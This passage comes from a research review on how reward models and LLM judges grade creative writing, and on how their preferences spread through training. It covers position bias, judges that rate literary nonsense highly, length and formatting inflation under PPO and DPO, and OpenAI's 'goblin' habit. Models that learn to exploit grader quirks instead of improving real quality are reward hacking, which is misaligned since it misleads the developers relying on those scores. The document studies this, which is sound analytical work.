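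They also measured how rare each phrase's wording was in the models' training data, which contained trillions of words. An increase of one standard deviation in rarity roughly doubled the odds that a phrase was judged creative. The writers still judged about 91% of the phrases in the rarest quarter not to be creative, but a high figure is expected because they considered only about 7% of all phrases original. Unusual wording is a poor guide to creativity by itself. About a quarter of the creative phrases had wording that was more common than average, such as "Even when you're here, you're not here", from one of the human stories.

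In the models' passages, rarer phrases were less likely to fit their context, but rarity had no detectable effect on fit in the human passages. In a smaller test, GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 failed in similar ways. GPT-5 described a character saying a morning blessing "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". The phrase is certainly new, but a writer judged that it didn't work in the passage. For either model, the odds of a phrase being creative were about half those for human authors. The test used only five passages from each model, though, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

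For these writers, an image must serve a purpose in its passage. A grader that gives credit for any surprising combination of words would reward the whisper and the chairs, and would overlook a plain sentence that a professional admired.

### Expertise, reading time and genre

Taste appears to vary with literary background. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) modelled each reader's judgements of creative writing as a weighted combination of textual features, then sorted the readers into two groups by those weights, without using their backgrounds. Most readers from general audiences fell into the same group, while a set of readers that included literature students was split between the two. Expertise made a smaller difference in ordinary chatbot votes, where experts favoured wordy answers only slightly less than non-experts did.

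Professionals in these studies also read much more slowly, so it is hard to tell how much their training matters. The *LiteraryTaste* readers took two to five hours to complete the survey and judge 100 pairs, or at most three minutes per pair of roughly 300 words. The writers who edited AI paragraphs spent about seven minutes on 200 words, and those who looked for creative phrases spent at least twelve minutes on 400. Someone reading quickly may enjoy a metaphor like a whisper that embarrasses the chairs, and only later wonder what it means. Porter and Machery's explanation also depends on reading time, since they think human poems reward study and their participants had little reason to do it. A fair test would give lay readers and professionals the same texts and the same amount of time. If lay readers marked down empty metaphors when they read more slowly, developers could improve their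 preference data by paying ordinary raters to spend longer on each answer, but otherwise they would need to hire writers.

Genre also matters, because imagery is part of what fiction readers want but can obscure a fact about honey. The nine professional writers preferred the top-scoring revisions in non-fiction and marketing as well as in fiction. For lay readers, the evidence closest to a factual answer comes from the tests of long words and jargon, where they preferred the plainer version. Their mild liking for imagery in fiction is therefore a weak reason to expect them to want it in an answer about food safety.

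## How machine graders judge creative writing

Lay readers of fiction seem to like vivid imagery, and professional writers object to it when it conveys little. Developers can't pay either group to compare every story or poem a model writes, so reward models and LLM judges do much of this grading. How often these graders agree with people depends a lot on which texts they compare and whose preferences count as correct.

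### Agreement with human readers

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on WritingPreferenceBench, which has 1,800 pairs of texts in English or Chinese, including poems, stories, speeches and adverts. A grader scores a point when it picks the text that human annotators preferred, so guessing would give 50%. Seven reward models averaged about 58%, and 14 LLM judges averaged 53.9%. One reward model, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, reached 81.8% on the English pairs.

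Graders did much better on *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025), a test made up of 2,480 pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where people write fiction in response to prompts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best ready-made judge, picked the more popular story 73% of the time. Reward models that the researchers trained on the forum's older stories reached 78%.

How each team built its pairs probably explains much of this gap. Language models wrote all the texts in WritingPreferenceBench, and an automatic filter removed those with serious errors. Trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3. Ying and colleagues kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text, the scores differed by at least one point and nothing else, such as a large difference in length, could explain the preference. Most pairs therefore contrast an original text with a competent but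 predictable one, so a reward model that had mainly learned to spot mistakes would have little basis for choosing between them.

People wrote all the *LitBench* stories, and readers' upvotes determined which story in a pair was better. The winner needed clearly more upvotes and had to have been posted later, so that it couldn't win just by having more time to collect votes. In 50 pairs that the researchers read, winning stories often had a twist or a clever joke, while losing ones could be dry, confusing or oddly worded. These differences may be easier for a machine to detect than a difference in originality between two polished AI texts.

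The trained reward models also had the advantage of learning from 43,827 earlier pairs from the same forum. They scored 78%, which shows that a model can learn what those readers upvote, but other readers may want something different. The reward model trained on professional writers' edits had the same limitation.

Both teams tried to stop graders from succeeding by picking the longer text. In the Reddit data, the winning story was longer in 65% of pairs, so Fein, Russo and colleagues removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. A reward model trained without this correction usually chose the longer story. WritingPreferenceBench matched lengths less closely. Its preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and its rejected ones 840, though a few very long texts account for much of that difference. The medians were 962 and 792. Always picking the longer text would probably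 have beaten chance, which means that many of the graders can't have been following length alone.

The annotators' instructions discouraged some kinds of ornate prose. Annotators had to judge whether a text stayed fluent or sacrificed fluency to "overly ornate or complex sentences", and the instructions listed misplaced technical words such as "quantum" as an example of a fault. But the instructions also rewarded stylistic flair and vivid description. A grader that favored all ornate writing should therefore have lost some accuracy. A low score doesn't show that a grader had this preference, though, because Ying and colleagues didn't measure how ornate the texts were.

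### Does reasoning help?

The 81.8% result comes from one model in one language, so it is limited evidence that graders judge writing better when they reason first, which Ying and colleagues conclude is true of reward models. Across both languages, the three reward models that reason averaged about 65%, and one of them scored only 50.3% in Chinese. The four conventional reward models averaged 52.7%, but one of them specialises in maths. Two of the four also have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error.

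*LitBench* tests the effect of reasoning more directly, by comparing similar reward models trained with and without written reasoning. Reasoning lowered accuracy from 78% to 72%. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning, so the models may have learned to imitate explanations that had little to do with what readers liked. The LLM judges that Ying and colleagues tested were also no more accurate when they were reasoning models. The best reward model's lead may come more from its training than from reasoning in general.

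Ying and colleagues also found that a grader's accuracy could vary greatly between genres. Some of this variation is probably due to chance. Nearly all the scores for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that there were only about 11 pairs and the lowest score, 18.2%, represents two correct answers.

The results for English scripts are harder to dismiss. Of the 14 LLM judges, 13 preferred the script that the annotators had rejected in more than half of the pairs, and three did so in about 83% of them. A judge guessing at random would do so in about 50%. These judges seem to share a taste that conflicts with the annotators'. But judging by the scores, there were only about 23 pairs, so a few unusual ones could have misled all the judges.

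### Newer judges and the order of the texts

Newer models still judge creative writing less well than people do. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested a more recent group of judges on 263 pairs of texts from WritingPreferenceBench. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. The table gives each judge's accuracy and how often it contradicted itself by choosing the same position both times. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives its accuracy on the remaining pairs.

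| LLM judge | Picks the text people preferred | Contradicts itself when the order changes | Accuracy when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 63.9% | 21% | 68% |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 61.6% | 16% | 64% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 18% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.7% | 43% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 62% | 72% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 11% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 46% | 55% |
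| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 79% | 55% |

When a judge gives opposite verdicts on the same pair, one is right and the other is wrong, which pulls its accuracy towards 50%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did this on 163 pairs. On the other 100, its verdicts matched the annotators' 72 times. Kimi-K2.6 rarely reversed a verdict, but its overall accuracy was similar because its consistent verdicts often differed from the annotators'. A developer could improve DeepSeek's verdicts by asking for each one twice and discarding those that change, but this would do little for Kimi.

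GPT-5.2 had both problems. Even on the 142 pairs where its verdict didn't depend on the order, it was right only 78 times, which is not clearly better than guessing. Giving it written criteria for good writing raised its overall accuracy to 57.2%. The same criteria changed the other judges' accuracy by less than 1.5 percentage points, mostly for the worse. None of these judges is among the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

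### High marks for nonsense

A grader may give an ornate text a high score because it favors ornament, because it favors prose that resembles familiar AI writing, or because it didn't check whether the text means anything. Agreement rates can't separate these explanations, but experiments on the texts themselves can help.

Christoph Heilig, an academic at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, found that OpenAI's models would praise elaborate nonsense, according to *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, an AFP report in The Star. He started with three short, plain sentences in which a man walks down a rainy street and sees a surveillance camera. He then rewrote them in increasingly far-fetched ways, adding references to the body, film noir atmosphere and technical jargon, and asked the models to rate the literary quality out of 10. One of the most extreme versions included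 the words "corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash".

The versions Heilig tested, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, consistently rated such nonsense higher, even with reasoning switched on. After he published a similar experiment, he noticed that GPT began to call some of his phrases a "literary experiment". He suspects that OpenAI had trained the model to recognise them. If so, a test that reuses those phrases could make a newer model look more discerning than it is.

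The AFP report gives no scores or number of trials, so the size of the effect is unclear. The design also makes a text more ornate and less meaningful at the same time. Suppose we asked a grader to compare the golden frost answer about honey with this one:

> The jar kneels in its own amber, and glucose forgives the spoon.

The golden frost and kneeling jar answers are both ornate, but only the golden frost answer includes the fact that the honey is safe. A grader that favoured ornament but also took meaning into account would score the golden frost answer above the plain one and give the kneeling jar answer a low score, whereas a grader that responded only to literary-sounding words might give both ornate answers high scores. Because Heilig's most ornate texts were also close to meaningless, the results are better evidence that GPT models fail to penalise nonsense than that they prefer good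 ornate prose to good plain prose.

Heilig also found that adding nonsense to an argument could make GPT's verdict on it either more or less favourable. A simple preference for ornament would only make verdicts more favourable, so the added phrases may have confused the models in other ways.

Henry Shevlin, of the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, agreed that this kind of text can disrupt an AI's judgement but doubted that people are very different. Orwell's account of students who praised bombast gives that view some support, but lay readers' preference for easily understood poems counts against it. To settle the question, people would need to rate Heilig's texts too. Shevlin also worried about AI working with little human oversight, such as language models reviewing submissions to academic journals.

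LLM judges can also overlook a lack of substance in ordinary prose. Chen, Dong and colleagues describe a long research report written for someone who wanted to simulate an electric field around a molecule but didn't know which way the molecule faced. The report covered software and general methods at length but included only a few sentences on that difficulty. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, so it isn't evidence of how often such mistakes occur.

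### Removing words and images from literary passages

In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) produced degraded versions of each of five famous literary passages, with simpler vocabulary, flatter rhythm, no imagery, a generic voice, simpler sentence structure or all of these changes together. The controlled rewrites of chatbot answers never removed imagery. DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons before answering, rated every version of the passages out of 10, and Moëll repeated the process five times.

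Simplifying the vocabulary lowered the rating by only 0.4 points on average, the smallest loss of any change, including removing imagery. Simplifying the structure lowered it by 2.8 points, and making the voice generic lowered it by 2.3. The effect of a generic voice varied widely between authors, with Virginia Woolf's passage losing 5.7 points and George Orwell's losing 0.4. All the changes combined lowered the rating by 5.6 points on average. Ratings from a second model, Qwen's QwQ, followed broadly the same pattern.

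These results suggest that LLM judges don't simply reward fancy words. In a separate test, DeepSeek R1 gave news articles about 6 out of 10, although they had the most difficult language of the six kinds of writing tested. Literary prose scored 9 or 10 with much easier language. The model's explanations often listed vocabulary as a strength, yet simpler vocabulary hardly affected its ratings, so the explanations are a poor guide to what influences its scores.

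The loss from removing imagery is harder to interpret. Woolf's images contribute more to a passage than decoration does to a chatbot answer, so a good reader might also object to their removal. The originals may also have been in the model's training data. In the other test, it named the author or work in six of its 30 explanations, including those for four of the five literary texts, so it could have marked down an altered classic partly because it differed from the original. Moëll's results and Heilig's are compatible, since a model could rate a text about the same after an easier word replaces a difficult one and still rate a whole text of literary-sounding nonsense highly.

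### Preference for AI stories

A judge could favour ornate AI prose because it resembles other AI writing. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compares machine and human judgements of such prose. It uses 100 human stories from the same Reddit forum and 100 AI stories written by five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A panel of 115 people and one LLM judge, Llama-3.3-70B, rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, with authorship hidden. The table shows the average ratings for six of these qualities.

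| Quality | People: human stories | People: AI stories | Llama: human stories | Llama: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity overall | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |

People's ratings clearly favoured AI stories on only two of the 11 qualities, authenticity and elaboration (defined as richness of detail and depth of development). Llama's ratings favoured them on all 11. Llama gave every AI story the maximum score for creativity, originality and four other qualities, so those scores couldn't be used to tell a good AI story from a mediocre one.

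Novelty scores are better evidence than overall creativity scores that Llama favours AI stories more than people do. For novelty, Llama rated AI stories 0.70 points higher than human ones, while people rated them only 0.15 points higher. For overall creativity, the gaps were almost the same, at 0.10 points for Llama and 0.11 for people. Llama's gap was statistically clear because its scores barely varied, whereas people's varied a lot. The scale stopped at 5, which may have hidden a larger gap in Llama's creativity scores.

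Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, but Llama wrote none of the stories. If style was the cause, Llama was responding to features that its writing shares with that of other models. Reward models' scores also vary with how closely an answer resembles particular models' writing. The human stories came from an amateur forum, so they may also have contained more mistakes. Llama rated them 0.57 points lower for fluency, while people rated them 0.19 points lower.

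The human ratings are noisy because each story received only about two. Every story was available in English and Italian, and 91% of the raters were native Italian speakers. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories into Italian, so many raters may have compared AI stories with AI translations of human stories. That could have hidden some of the stylistic differences that Llama detected.

Llama also seemed to judge creativity differently from people. Its creativity scores were most closely related to its elaboration scores and had no detectable relation to its surprise scores. People's creativity ratings were more closely related to novelty, originality and surprise. The definition of elaboration mentions vivid descriptions, so Llama may have treated descriptive writing as a sign of creativity. This is indirect evidence of a preference for ornate prose, because a story can be detailed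 without being ornate.

Not all LLM judges prefer AI writing. *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025) compared two judges with human raters. GPT-4o tended to score AI texts above human ones, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed better with the human raters, so the researchers chose it as their judge. *CLIN* (2026) tested seven LLM judges on short Persian texts. Their agreement with people depended on whether a person or a model had written the text, more so for overall creativity and emotion than for more narrowly defined qualities. A developer who checked a judge only on human stories could therefore misjudge how well it would rate AI stories.

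### Judges followed through training

If training makes models write more predictably, it might also teach them to favor predictable writing when they act as judges. Better stories would then score no higher, and training a model on those scores would not push it to write them. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested this in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* with two families of small models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. Both families begin with a base model trained to predict text. The models then learn to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) and to favor preferred answers over rejected ones (direct preference optimization, or DPO). OLMo-2 also has a final stage of reinforcement learning.

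The researchers had a language model read each story and measured how surprising it found the text:

surprise = average of −ln(probability the reader model gave to each successive word or part of a word)

A word's surprise is 0.69 if the reader gives it a probability of 50%, and 2.30 if the reader gives it 10%. A lower average means a more predictable story. In both families, models wrote more predictable stories after training. With a base model from the other family as the reader, the trained OLMo-2 models' stories were 7% to 9% less surprising than those of their own base model, and the trained Zephyr models' stories were 24% to 25% less surprising than those of theirs.

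Each model then judged 200 pairs of stories from the other family. For every pair, the researchers recorded the probability that the judge gave to choosing story X over story Y, averaged over both orders, and fitted this formula:

probability of choosing X = a + b × (surprise of X − surprise of Y) + c × (difference in log length)

A negative b means the judge favours the more predictable story when length is held constant. OLMo-2's final judge had a b of −0.069 when asked which story was better. The two stories in a typical pair differed by 0.40 in surprise, so the judge's chance of choosing the less predictable one was about 2.8 percentage points lower than if predictability had made no difference. The base model's figure was 2.3 points, so training added only about half a point.

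The table gives b for every judge. Its last two columns report a basic competence check, in which the judges compared 60 stories with copies whose words were shuffled.

| Judge | b when asked which is better | Picks the real story as "better" | Picks the real story as "more creative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | −0.057 | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo-2 after SFT | −0.048 | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 after DPO | −0.064 | 98% | 47% |
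| OLMo-2 final | −0.069 | 98% | 48% |
| Zephyr base | +0.024 | 97% | 88% |
| Zephyr after SFT | +0.023 | 88% | 13% |
| Zephyr after DPO | +0.076 | 98% | 40% |

The researchers estimated that no trained judge's preference for predictable stories grew by as much as one percentage point. These estimates are uncertain because the study used only ten writing prompts. The true growth could be as much as about 2.7 points on a typical pair of stories and 5 points on the pairs that differed most. Each pair also contained stories from different stages of training, so a judge that favoured stories from later stages could appear to favour predictable ones.

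These results don't necessarily conflict with Llama's preference for AI stories. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether training strengthens a preference for predictable writing in models with 7 billion parameters, using only AI-written stories. A much larger judge could still prefer AI stories to human ones, either because it had that preference before the later stages of training or because it favors features of AI writing other than predictability.

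Training changed how the judges used the word "creative". Both base models preferred real stories to scrambled ones, but every trained judge failed when asked which was more creative. Most of them tended to answer "A" whichever text came first. Zephyr after SFT chose the scrambled version 87% of the time. When asked which text was better, the same judge chose the real story 88% of the time, so it could tell the two apart. The researchers suggest that it treated "creative" as meaning "unusual", whether or not the text made sense.

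That result is evidence of a failure to consider meaning, as in Heilig's tests. A liking for ornament can't explain it, because each scrambled copy contained exactly the same words as the real story. Here, though, rewording the prompt was enough to correct the failure. Asking GPT whether a text is coherent, as well as asking about its literary quality, might help in the same way.

The trained judges had other problems that a developer would need to correct. When asked which story was more creative, judges in both families became more likely to choose the longer one as training progressed. When asked which was better, Zephyr's judges also shifted towards longer stories, but OLMo-2's final judge favoured shorter stories more strongly than its base model had. The final judges' answers to the creativity question also depended more on the order of the stories. Even with the more reliable wording,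 the judges chose the story written for the given prompt over one written for a different prompt only 50% to 70% of the time.

Nik Khah and Bahreini then tried to pair stories by the same model that differed only in predictability. When they made Zephyr's word choices more random, its stories became less predictable but also less coherent. One story described a river that hadn't existed for centuries, then treated its absence from a map as a mystery. Stories chosen from ordinary output because they were unusually unpredictable had similar problems. The researchers read eight pairs without knowing which story was which and preferred the more predictable one in six.

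A judge's preference for predictable stories may therefore be justified. The people in Tutone and colleagues' study also rated more predictable stories slightly higher, particularly for how well a story achieved its purpose. To test whether a judge undervalues originality, researchers would need unpredictable stories that still make sense, perhaps by human authors, and reliable human ratings of their quality.

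## How a preference for a style changes the trained model

Training can turn raters' slight preferences about style into strong tendencies in a model. How much more the model uses a style depends on how much extra reward the style gets and on how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting behaviour.

### From a slight preference to a habit

Suppose a model starts out writing ornate prose in a share p₀ of its answers, and a reward model adds b points to any ornate answer. After training, the share is p. The bonus adds b × p to the average reward, but the model also pays a penalty for drifting from its starting point. The standard penalty is a constant, β, multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If ornate and plain answers are otherwise alike, training maximises

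b × p − β × [p × ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))]

Raising p pays until the next small increase costs as much in penalty as it earns in bonus. Setting the two equal gives

p/(1 − p) = p₀/(1 − p₀) × e^(b/β)

Training therefore multiplies the odds of ornate prose by e^(b/β). If b = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the multiplier is e^5, or about 148. A model that originally wrote ornate prose in 20% of its answers (odds of 0.25) would then do so in 97% of them (odds of about 37). This change adds about 0.39 points of reward and incurs a penalty of only 0.15.

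Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a bonus of 0.5 corresponds to a modest preference, with raters picking the ornate version 62% of the time. If the reward model fits the raters' choices exactly, e^b equals their odds of picking the ornate version, and the multiplier is those odds raised to the power 1/β, which is the tenth power when β = 0.1. The table shows where a style that starts at 20% would end up.

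| Raters who pick the ornate version | Share after training, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 21% | 36% | 65% |
| 55% | 23% | 65% | 97% |
| 60% | 27% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 62% | 29% | 97% | over 99.9% |

The calculation assumes that training runs until no further gain is possible. Developers usually stop earlier, so real changes should be smaller. It also assumes that ornate and plain answers receive the same reward apart from the bonus. If ornament also made answers less clear and lowered their reward by c points, the multiplier would be e^((b − c)/β), and the style would become rarer if c exceeded b. The starting model must also use the style sometimes, because multiplying odds of zero leaves them at zero.

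Another assumption is that the penalty always measures drift from the same starting model. Some developers train in rounds and measure drift from the previous round's model, so the multiplier applies again in each round. With b and β both at 0.1, a style that starts at 20% would reach 40% after one round, 65% after two and 83% after three.

Best-of-n selection has no such penalty. If selection depended only on whether an answer had a certain style, a style found in 20% of answers would appear in 1 − 0.8^n of the selected answers, or 83% with eight candidates. The increase is much smaller when other differences between the candidates matter more.

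### Experiments that traced formatting and length to the reward

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested how little biased data it takes to make a reward model prefer formatted answers. They started with UltraFeedback, a public set of answers scored by GPT-4, and removed every example with the format being tested. They then added pairs of answers that were identical except that the preferred one had bold type or a list. The table shows how often the resulting reward models picked the formatted version in 200 new pairs of the same kind.

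| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Picks bold type | Picks the list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

Even the largest of these additions was no more than about 500 pairs. But the researchers had removed all the examples that might have offset their effect. In ordinary data, where lists appear in both winning and losing answers, 500 pairs would probably have less influence.

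The reward models also showed this preference when they selected answers. A Llama 3 model wrote several answers to each prompt, and a reward model biased towards bold type and lists chose one. As the number of candidates grew, the share of chosen answers with bold type rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. Both formats also became more common with a reward model trained without the added pairs, so removing formatted examples from the data had not made it neutral.

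Training had a larger effect than selection. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues started with an earlier version of Llama 3 that rarely used bold type. They trained it with a single round of DPO, with three rounds of DPO on newly written answers, and with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method of reinforcement learning. The last two rows of the table show models that other teams trained from the same version of Llama 3, using reward models with no deliberate bias.

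| Model | Answers with bold type | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |
| Another team's DPO, several rounds | 41.5% | 48.7% |
| Another team's PPO | 7.9% | 57.4% |

Three rounds of DPO increased formatting much more than one round did, even though both used the same number of prompts. The formula predicts this, because the researchers reset the reference model after each round. Scoring fresh answers also gives the model repeated chances to learn which features the reward model scores highly.

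The three rounds multiplied the odds of bold type by about 100 but the odds of lists by only 3.4. Yet the biased reward model had picked the two formats at similar rates in the test pairs, 83% for bold type and 80% for lists. Those rates don't measure how much higher the chosen answer scored, so bold type may have raised scores more than lists did. Lists also suit fewer requests than bold type, which a writer can use almost anywhere.

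One of the other teams' models used bold type in 41.5% of its answers after training on ordinary preference data, more than any model trained with the biased rewards. The added pairs may therefore account for only part of the increase in the experiment. This is a concern for developers because a model can learn to use bold type often even if no one deliberately adds biased data.

Earlier work found a similar pattern for length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained small Llama models with PPO on three datasets, WebGPT (human judgements of long answers to general questions), Stack (technical answers ranked by upvotes) and RLCD (machine-made conversations). To measure how much the reward had risen for reasons other than longer answers, they sorted answers into groups of similar length and measured the rise within each group.

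| Dataset | Average length before and after (tokens) | Reward gain not due to length | Wins against starting model | Wins when length was the only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 to 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 to 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 to 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all the apparent improvement came from longer answers. For the last column, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that scored an answer only on how close it came to a target length. Surprisingly, the models trained this way won about as often as those trained with the reward model.

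LLM judges decided the wins, and they may have favoured length themselves, but that doesn't fully explain the result. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting WebGPT model produced longer text than training on length did, yet those answers won only 48% of comparisons. Training for length must have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the drift penalty discouraged empty repetition, so the model had to include more detail to make its answers longer.

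They also tripled the penalty, from 0.04 to 0.12. On WebGPT, the average answer after training shrank from 230 tokens to 120, as the formula predicts, but on the other two datasets the length hardly changed. Answers in Stack were already close to the maximum length, so no reward could lengthen them much. These results come from 2023 reward models. Some newer ones give padded answers lower scores, as the tests on maths solutions showed, and a model trained on those scores could just as easily learn to write too little.

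### OpenAI's goblins

The clearest case from a commercial product is a growing habit of putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into metaphors, which OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces to a reward for a playful personality.

OpenAI first noticed the habit in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was too familiar, and a safety researcher who had seen it mention goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in a check of verbal tics. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. Nobody found this alarming until GPT-5.4, which mentioned the creatures much more often.

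The increase was concentrated among users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". Its instructions told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response mentioned the word about 78 times as often as other ChatGPT responses.

The instructions alone could have caused some of that difference, so OpenAI looked at the training. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it tended to score the answers with those words higher.

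That reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present. Yet as mentions of creatures became more common in Nerdy answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without those instructions. The e^(b/β) formula can't account for this because it treats each prompt separately, so a style should not spread on prompts where it earns no bonus. A real model uses the same parameters to answer every prompt, so a change that raises the score on some prompts can alter its answers to others.

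Later training could then reinforce the habit, because developers often reuse a model's own answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI found many examples that mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did without that setting, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress the mentions.

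This is strong evidence that rewarding one style can spread a particular kind of imagery well beyond its intended use. The reward may not have been the only cause, since OpenAI describes no second training run without it. The 76.2% figure counts datasets, so the size of the bonus for mentioning a goblin remains unknown. The case also doesn't show that people like such metaphors. OpenAI doesn't specify whether people or a model supplied the Nerdy scores, and the users who wrote in were complaining.

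### Familiar wording and lost variety

Raters may also prefer text because it is familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling*. They argue that it helps explain why a trained chatbot asked five times for a joke about coffee may tell the same one each time. They cite long-standing findings in psychology that people tend to like what they have seen before and to trust what is easy to read.

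The test for the bias used 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. A language model that had not had preference training assigned each answer a probability. More probable answers tended to get higher helpfulness ratings, and this held for two different models. However, even when two answers are equally correct, the more probable one may also be clearer or better organised, which would give raters a good reason to prefer it.

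*Verbalized Sampling* also derives what such a bias would do in training. If the reward includes a bonus of α times the logarithm of a text's probability under the starting model, the penalised optimum is

new probability ∝ (starting probability)^(1 + α/β) × e^(true reward/β)

Suppose the model has three equally good ways to open an answer about honey, with starting probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and the probabilities become 66%, 24% and 11%. If α is four times β, they become 92%, 7% and 1%. The bias acts as a tiebreaker, so it matters most for requests with many acceptable answers, such as requests for poems or stories.

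The researchers estimated α at 0.57 and 0.65. These values can't be used directly in the formula because they are based on the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole text. The data support the direction of the effect, but its size in actual training is uncertain.

Other evidence links the loss of variety to preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After preference training, models gave answers that all meant the same thing to 40% to 79% of the questions in a test of truthfulness. Nik Khah and Bahreini got more predictable stories from trained models, which fits the same pattern. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models, on some datasets, are more varied than the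 human text they should match, and that supervised fine-tuning can correct either too little or too much variety.

Some of the variety survives training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked models for several responses at once, each with an estimated probability. In creative writing, the responses were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as when they asked for one at a time.

A preference for familiar text could encourage ornate or plain writing, depending on which is more familiar. It should favour stock images such as "a beacon of hope" over new ones. That fits with evidence that lay readers like poems that are easy to follow and that professional writers complain about cliché.

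Familiarity less obviously explains the rise of words like "delve" and "intricate", which were fairly uncommon before chatbots. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, investigated whether raters had rewarded such words. They had Llama 3.2 continue 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020, using one version from before preference training and one from after. The later version used "underscore" 125 times per million words, up from 4, and "nuanced" 51 times, up from 0.6. It used 814 words significantly more often than the earlier version did, and all but one of them more often than the original human-written abstracts did.

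The two versions also differ in their instruction tuning and safety training, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of preferences. Juzek and Ward therefore ran a rating experiment. They recruited 400 people from countries in Africa, Asia and elsewhere in the Global South, where AI companies often hire raters, and showed them pairs of abstracts of similar length. One abstract in each pair contained many of the words that the later Llama favoured and the other contained few. After careless participants were removed, 4,039 choices remained, and in 52.4% of them the participant chose the abstract with more of those words.

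If that preference is real, it is large enough to matter, because training with β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of the preferred style by about 2.6. But the evidence for it is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper's simplest test treats all the choices as independent, although a limited number of people made them and judged only 30 pairs. The second analysis allows for differences between people and pairs, but it tests the preference against zero instead of 50%. Its figures imply a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, so an even split remains plausible.

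The results for individual words are also mixed. "Nuanced" had the largest increase of any word, yet participants chose the wordier-sounding abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% when it didn't. They may have learned to recognise the word as a sign of AI writing. Juzek and Ward had excluded the best-known AI words, including "delve", from the test because participants might recognise them. Their results make raters a plausible source of the overused vocabulary, but nobody has traced those words to a particular reward as OpenAI did with the goblins.

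### Models known only from their output

Outsiders can measure how most commercial models write, but not the reward used to train them. For example, when Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, a different version was competing on Chatbot Arena. Findeis and colleagues collected the Arena version's published answers, gave the same prompts to the public version, and compared the two sets of answers with the trait measure they had used for human votes.

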